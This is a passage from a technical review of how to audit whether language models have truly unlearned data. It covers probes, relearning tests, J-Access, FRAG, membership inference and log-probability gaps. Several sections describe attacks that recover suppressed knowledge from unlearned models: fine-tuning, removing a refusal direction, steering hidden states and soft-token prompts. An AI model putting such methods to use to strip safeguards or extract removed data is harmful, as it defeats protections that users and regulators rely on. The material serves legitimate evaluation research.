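| Truth ratio | 0.947 | 0.996 | 0.234 | 0.542 |
| Word overlap | 0.722 | 0.934 | 0.203 | 0.456 |
| Representational similarity | 0.648 | 0.997 | 0.013 | 0.051 |

The new score's combined stability was 0.932, ahead of the logit lens at 0.879. Its 0.024 lead over the truth ratio in AUROC is less certain and could be due to chance, because an AUROC near 0.97 has a standard error of about 0.02 with 30 models in each group. The same researchers designed the score and the revised stability formulas, so an independent replication would be useful. *Open-MMUnlearning* (2026) has since run the same kind of tests on metrics for models that handle images as well as text.

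Two of the internal metrics did badly. Representational similarity, here a statistic called centred kernel alignment (CKA), compares how two models arrange the same inputs relative to one another. The metric asks how far unlearning has moved the model's arrangement towards the reference's:

erasure = [CKA(unlearned, reference) − CKA(full, reference)] / [1 − CKA(full, reference)]

Unlearning can rearrange a model's hidden states without removing a fact, and a short round of training also rearranges them, regardless of what the model knows. A small denominator may make this problem worse. If the full model and the reference already have a similarity of 0.98, the denominator is only 0.02, so a change of 0.01 in the numerator moves the result by half the scale.

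Fisher information measures how sensitive a model's predictions are to small changes in each weight. The metric used the 0.1% of weights in each layer whose sensitivity in the reference model most exceeded their sensitivity in the full model. Using 1% or 0.01% instead hardly changed the result. Lee, Kim and Jo argue that this sensitivity reflects how training went more than the knowledge in the model, and that rounding the weights distorts it.

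### What a developer could do with the score

An Unlearning Depth Score of 0.77 best separated the models with the knowledge from those without it, and the researchers suggest it as a threshold. When they chose each method's best setting by the usual measures of forgetting, privacy and usefulness, only two of the eight methods scored above 0.77. When they also considered the Unlearning Depth Score, they chose a higher learning rate for NPO, which raised its score from 0.619 to 0.818.

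Using an internal measure to choose between finished models is safer than training against it. *Measure, Don't Optimize* (2026) reports that when models were trained to lower another internal measure, J-Access, their unlearned knowledge became easier to restore.

The score also varies widely by question type. In one model trained to answer "I don't know", it was 0.624 for the 21 yes/no questions and below 0.05 for every other type (people's names, book titles, biographical details and descriptions). The yes/no questions made up only 6% of the total but contributed nearly half of the overall average of 0.076. For biographical details, such as a birth city, the average was 0.049, so by this measure the model had lost almost none of that knowledge.

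Lee, Kim and Jo suggest that "I don't know" reaches deeper layers for yes/no facts because it works as a kind of denial of "yes", whereas it has no such relation to a name or a title. The position of the answer may be a simpler explanation. "Yes" is the first word of its answer, where the model learned to begin "I don't know". The other facts usually come after an opening such as "The author's full name is", which the test supplies, so the model is already past the point where it would have refused. Putting a yes/no fact at the end of a longer sentence would help distinguish the two explanations.

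### Where the score stops working

All the tests used TOFU, and the facts were mostly short. GPT-5.2 marked where each fact began in the answer. The researchers don't know how the method would extend to long passages or to conclusions that take several steps of reasoning.

Because each ratio is capped at 1, the score can't distinguish a model that matches the reference from one whose states are much more damaged. *Compared to What?* (Kaleem, 2026) documents this kind of over-unlearning in models that gave forgotten birth cities far lower probabilities than a never-taught model did. A large drop may also mean only that the full model couldn't use the copied state. For example, one of RMU's randomised states could ruin the prediction even if the knowledge survived elsewhere in the unlearned model's weights.

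The reference is the most demanding requirement. Once it exists, scoring one model takes about 19 seconds at 1 billion parameters and about three minutes at 8 billion. Without it, a developer can run only the second stage and average Δ_unl over all layers and questions. Across the 150 models, the rankings by this average and by the full score had a correlation of 0.994.

That figure is not very surprising. The first stage involves only the reference and the full model, so it gave all 150 unlearned models the same weights and divisors, which could hardly change their order. The fallback is therefore a sound way to choose between several attempts at forgetting the same data. A developer can't use it to judge whether the best attempt was good enough, because an average drop of, say, 0.8 means little without the drop that the reference would have caused. The 0.994 also doesn't justify comparing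 raw averages across different forget sets.

### Dividing the information between two models

*Auditing Language Model Unlearning via Information Decomposition* (Goel, Ritter and Gurevych, January 2026) measures how much a model's hidden states reveal about whether a text belonged to the forget set. The audit needs the original and unlearned models, and uses a retrained model only as a check. Let Y be the yes-or-no answer, B the original model's hidden state on the text, and U the unlearned model's. The mutual information I(Y; B) is the number of bits B reveals about Y. Without the hidden states, the uncertainty about Y is one bit if half the texts come from the forget set.

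Partial information decomposition splits what the two states reveal together into four parts:

I(Y; B, U) = unique to B + unique to U + shared + synergy

If each state alone determines the label, the whole bit is shared. If only the original model's state does, the bit is unique to B. Synergy is information available only from the two states together. Suppose U were a coin flip and B recorded only whether the coin matched the label. Neither alone would reveal anything about the label, but together they would determine it exactly.

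Goel and colleagues use the name "unlearned knowledge" for the part unique to B and "residual knowledge" for the shared part. To estimate the shared part, they train two linear probes to predict the label, one from B and one from U, both at the final hidden layer. The training loss is

½H₁ + ½H₂ + βD

where H₁ and H₂ are the two probes' prediction errors in bits (their cross-entropies), D is the average disagreement between their predictions, and β is a penalty. With a large β, the probes have to agree, so the first can't use information that is missing from U. The residual knowledge is the label's original uncertainty minus the average error that remains. If the agreeing probes leave 0.59 bits of uncertainty out of 1, the residual knowledge is 0.41 bits.

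That was the result for an 8-billion-parameter Llama model after gradient ascent on TOFU:

| Method | Unlearned knowledge (bits) | Residual knowledge (bits) | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient ascent | 0.22 | 0.41 | 0.63 |
| Gradient difference | 0.35 | 0.32 | 0.67 |
| NPO | 0.48 | 0.26 | 0.74 |
| SimNPO | 0.67 | 0.14 | 0.81 |
| RMU | 0.81 | 0.08 | 0.89 |
| Retrained reference | not reported | 0.002 | – |

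For scale, a probe that is equally confident about every text and right 86% of the time extracts about 0.41 bits, and one that is right 67% of the time extracts about 0.08. The near-zero figure for the reference model is a useful control, because a probe could also extract information from that model's states if the forget set were recognisable merely by its subject or style.

The last column, which isn't in the paper, is the sum of the part unique to B and the shared part. This sum should equal I(Y; B), which depends only on the original model, so it should be the same in every row. But it ranges from 0.63 to 0.89, and the sums for Gemma and Qwen models vary in the same way. At least one of the two estimates must be inconsistent across methods, so the exact number of bits deserves little weight.

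The probes are linear, and Goel and colleagues describe their estimate as a lower bound, so a high value is a warning, but a low value doesn't show that the knowledge is gone. RMU has the least residual knowledge in the table, yet in Chen and colleagues' relearning test, on a smaller model, its forgotten answers came back most strongly. The audit also measures whether the model's states mark a text as part of the forget set, not whether they contain "Porto". Unlearning could remove the city from a model and still make it react differently to questions about the novelist.

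### Residual knowledge and attacks

To see whether the measure has practical meaning, Goel and colleagues attacked unlearned models in two ways. One attack fine-tuned them on a few harmless examples. The other, orthogonalisation, removed a direction in the hidden states associated with refusing. The table shows how strongly each attack's success was associated with residual knowledge and, separately, with Min-K%++, which uses output probabilities to estimate whether a text was in the training data.

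| Model family | Fine-tuning: residual knowledge | Fine-tuning: Min-K%++ | Orthogonalisation: residual knowledge | Orthogonalisation: Min-K%++ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama | 0.60 | 0.41 | 0.45 | 0.24 |
| Gemma | 0.65 | 0.39 | 0.56 | 0.44 |
| Qwen | 0.71 | 0.51 | 0.51 | 0.38 |

The paper calls these figures correlations, although it obtains them from a regression. If they are correlations, residual knowledge accounts for between a fifth and a half of the variation in attack success. That is more than the output test accounts for in all six comparisons, but too little to predict how well a particular model will resist attack. The analysis also pools different unlearning methods and model sizes. A method that barely changes a model leaves it with more residual knowledge and makes it easier to attack, which alone could produce much of the association.

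The researchers also turned the probes into a filter for deployed models. If the two probes give probabilities p₁ and p₂ that a question concerns the forget set, the risk score is

½(p₁ + p₂) · (1 − |p₁ − p₂|)

For a question about one fictitious author's writing style, the probabilities were 0.92 and 0.85, giving a risk of 0.82, so the model would decline to answer. For a question about another author's popular book, they were 0.95 and 0.17. This disagreement suggested successful unlearning, and the risk was only 0.12. With RMU, the filter raised TOFU's measure of forgetting from 0.72 to 0.83 and lowered general usefulness from 0.51 to 0.49. But the filter, too, suppresses the knowledge instead of removing it, and computing p₁ requires the original model's hidden state for every question, so the developer would have to keep running the model that still contains the data.

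*An Information Theoretic Evaluation Metric for Strong Unlearning* (Jeon, Jeung and colleagues, 2026) proposes a related index that measures the mutual information between intermediate features and the labels a network should forget.

### A measure that needs only the unlearned model

An auditor who has neither a reference nor the original model can still examine how the unlearned model's hidden states are arranged. In *The Geometry of Ignorance*, Peleg, Alsheich and colleagues (2026) ask a model many questions about one subject, then ask them again with the identifying names replaced. For each question, they subtract the second hidden state from the first. They expect these differences to point in a similar direction if the model knows the subject, and to scatter if it doesn't.

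One measure averages the differences within batches, scales each average to length 1 and takes the mean squared distance between pairs. This equals 2 − 2c, where c is the average cosine similarity, so it is 0 when all the directions agree and 2 when they are at right angles on average. In ten models, the measure was always higher for TOFU's fictional authors, whom the models had never encountered, than for Harry Potter. The comparison is flawed because the Harry Potter questions share one fictional world, while 100 TOFU questions must cover at least five authors, since each author has only 20 questions. Different subjects could scatter the directions even in a model that knew them all.

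Peleg and colleagues then applied five unlearning methods to three models and three subjects, and attacked the results. When the attacker put hints in the prompt, models with more scattered hidden states tended to reveal less (a rank correlation of −0.51). But when the attacker steered the hidden states directly, recovery tended to increase with a related measure of spread (+0.48). An auditor therefore can't yet tell from scattered states alone whether a model has become safer or easier to attack. The researchers suggest that hints need one coherent direction to work with, while a dispersed representation gives a steering attack more directions to exploit, but they haven't tested this.

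## How far the internal diagnostics can be trusted

Researchers usually test unlearning metrics by comparing models that learned certain facts with models that never did. Dorna and colleagues did this for output metrics, and *Measuring the Depth of LLM Unlearning via Activation Patching* used the same kinds of model to check the Unlearning Depth Score. These comparisons don't include a model known to retain a fact that its outputs don't reveal, which is the case an auditor most needs to detect.

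### Models with known contents

Kaleem built models of all three kinds, using the birth cities of 156 invented people. The 12 possible cities, such as Lisbon and Oslo, are each a single token. The forget set covers 48 people and the retain set 60. No model learns about the other 48, who serve as controls. The models are versions of GPT-2 Small (124 million parameters) and Qwen3 (596 million).

- The *present* model learned about the forget and retain sets and answers almost every question correctly.
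- The *absent* model is a retrained reference, which learned only about the retain set. It gets 2% to 6% of the forgotten cities right, no better than guessing.
- The *suppressed* models start as copies of the present model. Kaleem ran NPO on them with the lower layers frozen, so that only the last one or three layers of GPT-2's 12 could change, or the last one or seven of Qwen3's 28. In the frozen layers, the hidden states are identical to the present model's, so the facts must still be there.

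To compare models at a similar stage, Kaleem used the first checkpoint that answered at most 15% of the forget questions correctly without losing too much retained knowledge or fluency. Each diagnostic then scored every person in the forget set, and AUROC measured how well those scores separated a model from the reference, with 0.5 again meaning chance.

The suppressed models' answers gave AUROCs of 0.52 to 0.55, or 0.51 to 0.58 with paraphrased questions. An auditor who saw only the answers would therefore pass models that still held the facts. The internal diagnostics did much better (first column of figures). The other columns are for ordinary unlearning, with no frozen layers.

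| Diagnostic | Suppressed, both models | NPO, GPT-2 | NPO, Qwen3 | RMU, Qwen3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe | 0.81–0.91 | 0.52–0.61 | 0.54–0.62 | 0.50–0.54 |
| Logit lens, middle layers | 0.88–1.00 | 0.51–0.55 | 0.32–0.42 | 0.76 |
| Gain from relearning | 0.65–0.80 | 0.61–0.69 | 0.58–0.61 | 0.82 |

The test was easiest for the logit lens, because many of the middle layers it used were frozen copies of the present model's. It was harder for probes at the last layer, which unlearning had changed in every suppressed model. Kaleem also acknowledges that a method could hide facts in ways that these models don't represent.

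Testing on models whose contents are known can also expose software bugs. An early version of Kaleem's code read some prompts at the wrong positions, so a GPT-2 model known to contain the forget set scored only 38% on it. After the correction, the model scored 100%. If the model's contents had been unknown, the low score could have been mistaken for successful unlearning.

### When probes and relearning disagree

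The probe results indicated that RMU had removed the facts from Qwen3. A probe found the right city for 10% of the forgotten people, both in the RMU model and in the reference model. But when Kaleem retrained the RMU model on half of the forgotten people, its accuracy on the other half rose much more than the reference model's did, which indicated that the facts were still there. The two diagnostics conflicted in this case even though both had detected the suppressed models.

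The evidence is weaker for NPO. On Qwen3, the AUROCs for probes and relearning overlap, and with 48 people per model, each has a standard error of about 0.06. Kaleem's case rests more on a second scale, on which the reference scores 0 and the present model 1. The NPO models score at most 0.11 on this scale with probes at three-quarters of the model's depth, and 0.70 to 0.84 with relearning. But the present model is a poor comparison for relearning, because it already answers nearly everything and has little room to improve. The RMU model scores 3.2 on the same scale. Chen and colleagues found that NPO models recovered far more than the reference on TOFU, which makes the disagreement between probes and relearning more believable.

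Both diagnostics can be right because they measure different things. A probe depends only on the hidden states, while relearning also depends on how easily training can change the weights back. Kaleem suggests that the weights may remain close to the old solution after the linear signal is gone. A developer who ends unlearning when probe accuracy reaches chance may therefore stop too soon.

A successful probe sets a lower bound on the information in a hidden state, but *Probe-Geometry Alignment* (2026) stresses that the probe's accuracy is meaningful only when compared with a null result. That null result can be well above chance, as it was for Gao and colleagues' retrained image classifiers. *Forgetting by Rewriting* (2026) recommends training several reference models with different random seeds and comparing their probe scores with the unlearned model's at every layer. A score far above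 the reference range suggests that hidden data remains, while one far below it suggests that the method erased more than retraining would have.

Relearning can also raise false alarms. *Existing Large Language Model Unlearning Evaluations Are Inconclusive* (Feng, Xu and colleagues, 2025) tested Phi-1.5, a model released before TOFU existed. Training it on multiple-choice questions about some of TOFU's fictitious authors clearly improved its accuracy on questions about others. The model had no earlier knowledge of these authors to recover, so the questions must share patterns that help a model guess. Testing on authors left out of the retraining data is therefore not enough by itself, and the reference model needs the same retraining.

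### How far something moved

Some measures record how much unlearning changed a model, which is a poor guide to what the model still knows. Kaleem tested a rule that counts a change as specific to the forgotten facts if hidden states for the forget set moved at least 1.5 times as far as those for the controls. On GPT-2, the rule rejected LEACE, a method that provably removes all linear information about a concept from hidden states. Probe accuracy after LEACE was zero, but the ratio was only 1.08 to 1.40. On Qwen3, the rule accepted a suppressed model whose first 27 layers were unchanged.

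Ataee and Triantafillou (2026), in *LLM Unlearning Evaluation with TRIAGE*, use Fisher information to estimate how sensitive the model's predictions on a set of texts are to each weight. They then compute how much these sensitivities shift during unlearning. They treat a large shift as evidence that the model changed, not as proof that it lost the knowledge.

Their comparison also includes texts from the same field whose content the model should keep. When they used RMU to remove hazardous knowledge from Llama 3.1 8B, the shift was 7.05% on the hazardous texts, 6.04% on these related texts and 0.24% on Wikipedia. The difference between the first two figures is within the error bars, but a comparison with Wikipedia alone would make the change look precisely targeted.

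### Answers that become too unlikely

A model that never learned where someone was born should not make the true city especially unlikely. Kaleem's GPT-2 reference gave the true city an average log-probability of −9.0 nats, and the Qwen3 reference gave −11.4. Each nat lost divides the probability by about 2.7. Every unlearned model gave the forgotten city a much lower probability than its reference did.

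Some of the drop is general damage, which Kaleem estimated from the people no model had learned about. The table separates this from the extra drop for forgotten people.

| Model | Drop for people never taught (nats) | Extra drop for forgotten people (nats) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, suppressed | 10.0–14.1 | 8.6–22.7 |
| GPT-2, NPO | 15.9–16.8 | 7.8–9.7 |
| Qwen3, suppressed | 13.4–21.4 | 38.8–44.3 |
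| Qwen3, NPO | 10.0–14.6 | 13.2–31.5 |
| Qwen3, RMU | 1.2 | 6.7 |

Even the smallest extra drop, 6.7 nats, makes the answer about 800 times less likely. The AUROC against the reference was between 0.10 and 0.17 for every unlearned model, including those that appeared clean when probed. Values this far below 0.5 mean that the scores separate the models well, with the unlearned model scoring lower.

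The signal shows that a model differs from one that never learned the facts. Whether it also shows that the model still holds them depends on how unlearning changed the probabilities of the other cities. If unlearning lowers only the probability of "Porto", the weights still depend on which city is correct, so they fail Deeb and Roger's strict definition of removal. If it lowers the probability of every city for the novelist, the probabilities may not indicate which one is right. Kaleem compares forgotten people with controls, not right cities with wrong ones, so the test can't distinguish these cases. The suppressed GPT-2 models still ranked the right city first for 14.6% of questions, so the right city was not always ranked last.

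Kaleem reports that Yang and Yeung (2026), in *Unlearning as Distribution Restoration*, found the same gap, but their figure of −2.82 nats is a gap in the opposite direction. It comes from models that closely matched a retrained reference on the phrasings used in training and unlearning. On new phrasings of the forgotten facts, these models' loss was 2.82 nats *below* that of a model that had never learned the facts. A lower loss means the model finds the facts more likely, so these models had kept knowledge of them. Yang and Yeung's parallel result is that gradient ascent and NPO pushed the loss on forgotten facts far above the reference's.

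### Trying a test on its own reference

Yang and Yeung ran their own tests on models with known contents. They used nine models of up to 1.7 billion parameters, with five random seeds each, which gave 45 models. They taught each one eight invented facts, four to forget and four to retain. They built the reference models by repeating the training without the facts to forget.

One reference can't represent every possible retraining. When Yang and Yeung rebuilt the references, the loss on individual forgotten facts shifted. About one shift in ten exceeded 0.93 nats in a typical model family and 2.92 nats in the noisiest. A gap smaller than this between an unlearned model and a single reference may be only training noise.

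The researchers' first certificate used fixed limits for damage to retained knowledge and for how well a model returned to its earlier state after relearning. The reference passed in only one of 45 cases because the limits were too strict. Even the taught model, before any unlearning, failed the limit on retained knowledge in 41 cases. Without a reference to test, the researchers might have blamed the unlearning methods for the failures.

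A second test worked better. For each fact i, it computes

Δᵢ = (unlearned model's loss on fact i) − (base model's loss on fact i)

where the base model learned none of the invented facts. The test does this for the forgotten facts and for similar facts that no model ever learned. If the forgotten facts tend to have lower values, the model probably retains some knowledge of them. This test rejected the taught model in all 45 cases and accepted the reference in 44.

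The test needs enough comparison facts to be able to reject any candidate model. It ranks all the values, and the strongest possible result is that every forgotten fact ranks below every unlearned one. With four of each, that ranking occurs by chance once in C(8,4) = 70 times. With 20 candidates to test, the standard correction for multiple tests requires a probability of at most 0.05/20, or 1 in 400, so the test could never reject any of them, however much a model remembered. With 16 comparison facts, the probability falls to 1 in C(20,4) = 4,845, and the test rejected 498 of 820 candidates.

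Passing the test doesn't show that the knowledge was removed. Yang and Yeung also took models that had been taught the answers to be forgotten and lowered those answers' scores by a fixed amount at the output, which left the knowledge intact. In 12 of 45 cases, these models passed the full set of output tests, including a check for answers that were too unlikely. On TOFU, by contrast, the second test rejected every candidate. The TOFU reference can partly guess the answers to be forgotten from their style, so they are much easier for it than unfamiliar questions, and no reasonable amount of forgetting would reach the level the test requires.

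### Forecasting which models will relearn

*Measure, Don't Optimize* asks whether an internal measure can predict recovery before anyone retrains the model. Its measure, J-Access, modifies the logit lens, which assumes that middle and final layers represent words in the same way. J-Access first estimates what the later layers would do to a middle-layer state:

J_ℓ = average of ∂h_T/∂h_ℓ

word scores = E · norm(J_ℓ h_ℓ)

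Here h_ℓ is the hidden state at layer ℓ, and h_T is a state at a later layer, at the same or a later token position. The matrix J_ℓ is a Jacobian, whose entries measure how much one number of h_T changes when one number of h_ℓ changes slightly. The average is over ordinary text, and norm is the rescaling that the model applies before its output matrix E. If J_ℓ were the identity matrix, the result would be the ordinary logit lens.

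The audit asks questions that concern a forgotten author without containing the answer. It keeps only those for which the model doesn't output the target words, in the main version the parts of the author's name. A question counts as a hit if any of these words ranks in the top ten at any of the chosen layers and positions. If A is the share of hits, then

J-Access = (A_unlearned − A_reference) / (A_original − A_reference)

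with all three shares measured on the same questions. For example, hit rates of 45% for the unlearned model, 10% for the reference and 60% for the original give 35/50 = 0.7.

The researchers measured 398 public models that OpenUnlearning had produced from TOFU with eight methods. The median J-Access was 0.69, and 85% of the models had a hit rate above the reference's. Chance alone would put about half of all models above the reference even if unlearning worked perfectly, so the share that was significantly above it after correction for multiple tests, 73%, is more informative. Results varied widely by method, from all the models trained to answer "I don't know" being above the reference to 46% of the NPO models, whose median J-Access was 0.00.

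To test the forecasts, the researchers retrained a selection of the models on some of the forgotten authors and then asked them about others. They retrained the reference model in the same way. Models with higher J-Access needed fewer steps to recover (a rank correlation of −0.70). A model counted as recovered when the average probability it gave the right answers reached half its original level. A model that had barely unlearned would start closer to that level, which could explain part of the correlation.

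J-Access was less closely correlated with the share of answers that came back beyond what the reference gained, at +0.35, or +0.33 after adjusting for the model's measured forgetting and general usefulness. Comparing only models unlearned with the same method raised the correlation to +0.45, and including words from the answers as well as names raised it further, to +0.71. But it was only +0.18 among models that passed the output test of forgetting, where a forecast would be most useful because a developer might release these models.

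J-Access also couldn't predict which facts would return. The version the researchers specified in advance had an AUROC of 0.504, and the best variant reached 0.555. The probability that the model assigned to the answer before retraining did slightly better, at 0.582. The researchers suggest that unlearning blocks a route that many facts share, so retraining on a few facts reopens it for the others. Similarly, Yoon and colleagues found that restoring a stock phrase brought back the names that followed it. Whatever the reason, the novelist could learn from a high score that the model is likely to relearn, but not whether "Porto" will be among the facts that return.

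Chen and colleagues forecast relearning from the weights. For each weight W_ij, which multiplies input j, they compute its relative importance to the forget set:

F_ij = |W_ij| × (size of input j on forgotten text) / (size of input j on retained text)

The importance to the retain set, R_ij, uses the inverse ratio. If D contains the squared weight changes from unlearning, their predictor is

FRAG = cos(F, D) − cos(R, D)

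where cos is cosine similarity. The score is high when unlearning changed weights that matter mostly to the forget set. The gradient for W_ij contains input j as a factor, so retraining on text that leaves this input near zero hardly moves the weight and can't easily undo the change.

Across 30 unlearned models, FRAG had a rank correlation of −0.78 with recovery, compared with −0.36 for the total distance the weights had moved. When Chen and colleagues excluded their own unlearning method, the correlations were −0.74 and −0.10. But on TOFU, FRAG averaged between 0.39 and 3.74 for the methods that zero selected weights and below 0.01 for every gradient method. FRAG therefore separates the two kinds of method well but, as the researchers acknowledge, ranks the gradient methods only coarsely.

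The best predictor may also depend on the attack. Peleg and colleagues compared their measures of how scattered the hidden states were with older measures of how far the states had moved. Their measures predicted better when the attacker put hints in the prompt or steered the hidden states, while an older similarity measure predicted better when the attacker used automatically optimised prompts. Only 11 of the 44 correlations remained significant after correction for multiple tests.

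### Training against the measure

If high J-Access predicts recovery, a developer might try to prevent recovery by training the model to lower its J-Access score. *Measure, Don't Optimize* tested this by adding a penalty on the score to the unlearning loss. Each of the first three rows in the table is an average over three random seeds. The other rows show ordinary unlearned models for comparison, some chosen for their high or low Unlearning Depth Score.

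| Model | J-Access | Unlearning Depth Score | Share of answers revived |
|---|---|---|---|
| No penalty | 0.67 | 0.75 | 0.283 |
| Weaker penalty | 0.57 | 0.78 | 0.347 |
| Stronger penalty | 0.55 | 0.76 | 0.387 |
| Gradient difference, high depth score | 0.09 | 0.97 | 0.025 |
| Gradient difference, low depth score | 0.62 | 0.34 | 0.800 |
| Preference loss for "I don't know" | 0.15 | 0.81 | 0.020 |

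The penalty lowered J-Access, but the model recovered more answers after retraining. General usefulness also fell, from 0.53 to 0.47. Comparison models with low J-Access recovered few answers, so the measure was informative until training targeted it.

J-Access depends on both what the model knows and how well the lens can read it. When developers unlearn models without training against the score, differences in J-Access between models can reflect differences in knowledge. Training a model to lower the score also rewards changes that only make the knowledge harder for the lens to read, so a low score after such training is weaker evidence that the knowledge is gone.

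That explains why the score could fall without recovery falling too, but not why recovery rose. The penalty may have diverted training from the rest of the unlearning loss. The Unlearning Depth Score stayed almost constant across the first three rows, so it didn't predict the rise either. Its value of 0.76 was also close to the 0.81 of the "I don't know" model, which recovered almost nothing. An independent internal measure is useful, but it can't replace a relearning test.

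Yang and Yeung's results show a similar problem with choosing between finished models. The usual criterion is how closely a model matches the reference on the phrasings used in training and unlearning. In 15 of their cases, they compared the model this criterion ranked best with one they chose using new phrasings and limits based on the reference. On the new phrasings, the first model was on average 5.17 nats from the reference and the second 0.80. The comparison favours the second model because they selected it partly on that distance, but this bias doesn't explain why the first did so badly. Unlearning had already trained the models on the phrasings that the usual criterion checks.

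An internal finding can still lead to a better method. Chen and colleagues' technique of zeroing selected weights follows the same idea as FRAG, but their evidence that it resists relearning came from retraining the models, not from a better FRAG score.

### Which claims the diagnostics support

| Result | Claim it supports | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| A probe finds more than it does in several retrained references | The hidden states carry extra information about the fact | Whether the model can use that information |
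| A probe finds no more than in the references | The layers tested have no extra linear trace of the fact | Other forms of storage, and recovery through relearning |
| Held-out facts return faster than in a reference given the same retraining | The weights still help to restore the facts | Where the information is |
| The answer is far less likely than in the references | The model differs from a retrained one | Whether the model still holds the fact |
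| J-Access is high | The model as a whole is more likely to relearn | Which facts will return |
| J-Access is low after training against it | Almost nothing | Whether unlearning removed anything |

Most of this evidence comes from invented facts in models of about a billion parameters or fewer. The proportions and correlations could be very different for a large model and for facts learned from many ordinary documents. The failures apply more widely, because a single counterexample refutes a general rule. If a small model can pass a linear probe and still relearn birth cities quickly, passing the probe doesn't by itself prove removal, whatever the model's size.

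## What outputs and comparisons of model versions reveal

The novelist has only a model's answers and so can't use probes or relearning tests. A regulator might also have the version from before the deletion, and an appointed auditor might see the hidden states of both versions.

### Signs of unlearning in ordinary answers

Unlearning can change a model's responses even to questions unrelated to the forgotten data. In *Unlearning Isn't Invisible*, Chen, Pal and colleagues (2026) gave the same prompts to a model and to an unlearned version of it, then trained a small classifier to tell their responses apart. They used two unlearning methods, RMU and NPO, to remove WMDP's hazardous knowledge. The classifier was right more than 90% of the time on unrelated prompts, and unlearning was easier to detect in larger models.

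Someone who sees only text can't count on that figure. The classifier worked either from text or from the hidden vectors that the model turns into word scores, and according to the study's poster, the signs of unlearning on unrelated prompts were clearest in the vectors. Papernotes' *Unlearning Isn't Invisible*, an unofficial summary, reports text-only accuracy of 54% for a 7-billion-parameter model after RMU, which is close to chance, and 96% for a 34-billion-parameter one. NPO was easy to detect from text even in the smaller model.

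This test only requires a classifier to distinguish a model from its unlearned version, so one that detected any kind of further training could score just as well. Even a perfect detector would show the novelist only that the provider had unlearned something, which could be anyone's data.

### Which question did the model unlearn?

Deepak, Mou and colleagues (2025), in *Identifying Unlearned Data in LLMs via Membership Inference Attacks*, tried to identify the specific item a model had unlearned. The details below come from another version of the paper, *FUMA*. They used gradient difference and LoRA to make each copy of Llama 2 7B unlearn a single question. An attacker then had to pick that question from five candidates, shown without answers. The candidates came either from the whole dataset or, in a harder test, from questions about the same person.

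| What the attacker used | Correct, any subject | Correct, same subject |
|---|---|---|
| Random guessing | 20.0% | 20.0% |
| The model's answers, judged by GPT-4 | 22.5% | 22.5% |
| Probabilities of several sampled answers | 22.7% | 20.7% |
| Size of the gradient on each question | 40.5% | 34.6% |
| Gradient in the LoRA weights relative to the other weights | 99.0% | 99.0% |

The attacks in the second and third rows need only the model's outputs. With 101 models, chance alone would move a score of 20% up or down by about four points, so neither result can be distinguished from guessing. The attacks in the last two rows need the weights. Unlearning trains the model intensively on one question, and the weights involved stay unusually sensitive to that question. In a further test with 2,878 possible questions, the attack first picked the three most likely subjects and then the most likely question.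 It was right for 90% of 30 models.

The 99% result depends on conditions that favour the attacker. Each model trained on a single question for 600 passes, and the attacker could see which weights belonged to LoRA. If a developer merged the LoRA update into the main weights before release, the attacker's situation would probably be closer to that in the 40% test.

These results are compatible with the detection study, because removing a whole field of hazardous knowledge can affect a model's style in all its outputs, but an outsider has little to notice when only one answer is removed.

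### When the prompt supplies the answer

An auditor with the weights can also try to force a forgotten answer into the output. In a soft token attack, the auditor adds vectors to the prompt instead of words, and adjusts them by gradient descent to make a chosen answer likely. If s stands for the vectors, the auditor looks for the s that minimises

−log p(answer | s, question)

Earlier researchers had used soft token attacks to extract supposedly unlearned information. In *Soft Token Attacks Cannot Reliably Audit Unlearning in Large Language Models*, Chen, Szyller and colleagues (2025) tested these attacks on the Who Is Harry Potter? and TOFU benchmarks and found that an auditor with strong access can use them to elicit any information from a model. A successful attack therefore doesn't show that the model had kept the knowledge.

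The vectors themselves can encode the answer. In Llama 2 7B, each vector consists of 4,096 numbers, so an auditor using ten vectors fits 40,960 numbers to one short answer, and must already know that the answer is "Porto" to do so. Retraining a model on the sentence that states the fact has the same problem, and similar controls would help. The auditor could also fit vectors for "Lisbon", and repeat both attempts on a model that never learned about the novelist. If "Porto" is easier to elicit than "Lisbon" only in the unlearned model, that is evidence that some knowledge of the fact remained.

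### Comparing outputs before and after deletion

Someone who recorded a model's outputs before asking for deletion can compare them with the outputs afterwards. Wang, Tian and colleagues (2025), in *TAPE*, developed an audit for image classifiers based on this difference:

δ = Y_before − Y_after

Each Y lists the probability that one model version assigns to each class, for each image in a set the user holds. With 250 images and ten classes, δ contains 2,500 numbers.

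The user first simulates deletions with their own images. For each image, they approximate a model trained without it by moving the original weights one gradient step, and they record how the outputs change. They then train a network to reconstruct each image from the change in outputs, and apply this network to the real δ. If the result resembles the deleted image, the provider's update must have carried information about that image.

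A second network uses the reconstructions to judge whether the provider removed the data. It was right 97.44% of the time on CIFAR-10 with 20 images to delete, and the reconstructions had an average cosine similarity of 0.973 to the deleted images. On another image set, STL-10, it was right 84.40% of the time even though the reconstructions bore little resemblance to the deleted images, with an average similarity of 0.174.

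Wang and colleagues treat a closer reconstruction as a sign that the model lost more information. But δ shows what the update revealed about an image, which can be a lot even if most of the image's influence stays in the model. Near-duplicates are also a problem. To strengthen the signal, the user slightly alters each image before submitting it for deletion. When the original stayed in the training data and the alteration was small, the audit could hardly detect whether the provider had deleted anything. The novelist's forty newspaper articles could have the same effect. The novelist would also find the simulation step difficult, because it uses the original model's gradients.

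### A gap in log-probability

Tiwary, Srivastava and Prathosh (2026), in *Widen the Gap, Hide the Gap*, propose a simpler comparison for language models. They argue that a provider owes the user evidence of deletion, and they call the ability to supply it auditability. For an answer y of T tokens to a question x, the gap between the original weights θ₀ and the unlearned weights θ_u is

G(x, y) = (1/T) Σₜ [log p_θ₀(yₜ | x, y₍<ₜ₎) − log p_θᵤ(yₜ | x, y₍<ₜ₎)]

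where y₍<ₜ₎ means the answer's earlier tokens. Suppose the probability of "Porto" falls from 0.9 to 0.09 and the other four tokens of the answer keep theirs. The gap is then (log 10)/5, or about 0.46.

Auditability is the AUROC with which this score separates the forget set from the retain set. A value of 1 means that every answer in the forget set lost more probability than any answer in the retain set. Tiwary and colleagues applied this test to eleven unlearning methods on TOFU, where each method had to forget 10% of its authors. They also judged whether each method forgot, retained other knowledge and avoided leaking which data it had unlearned. Their verdicts are for a 3-billion-parameter Llama model. CEU, PDU, SatImp, UNDIAL and WGA are newer gradient-based losses.

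| Method | Auditable | Avoids leakage | Forgets | Retains | AUROC, 3B model | AUROC, 8B model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CEU | No | Yes | No | No | 0.695 | 0.797 |
| DPO | Yes | No | Yes | Yes | 0.997 | 1.000 |
| Gradient ascent | No | Partly | No | No | 0.543 | 0.623 |
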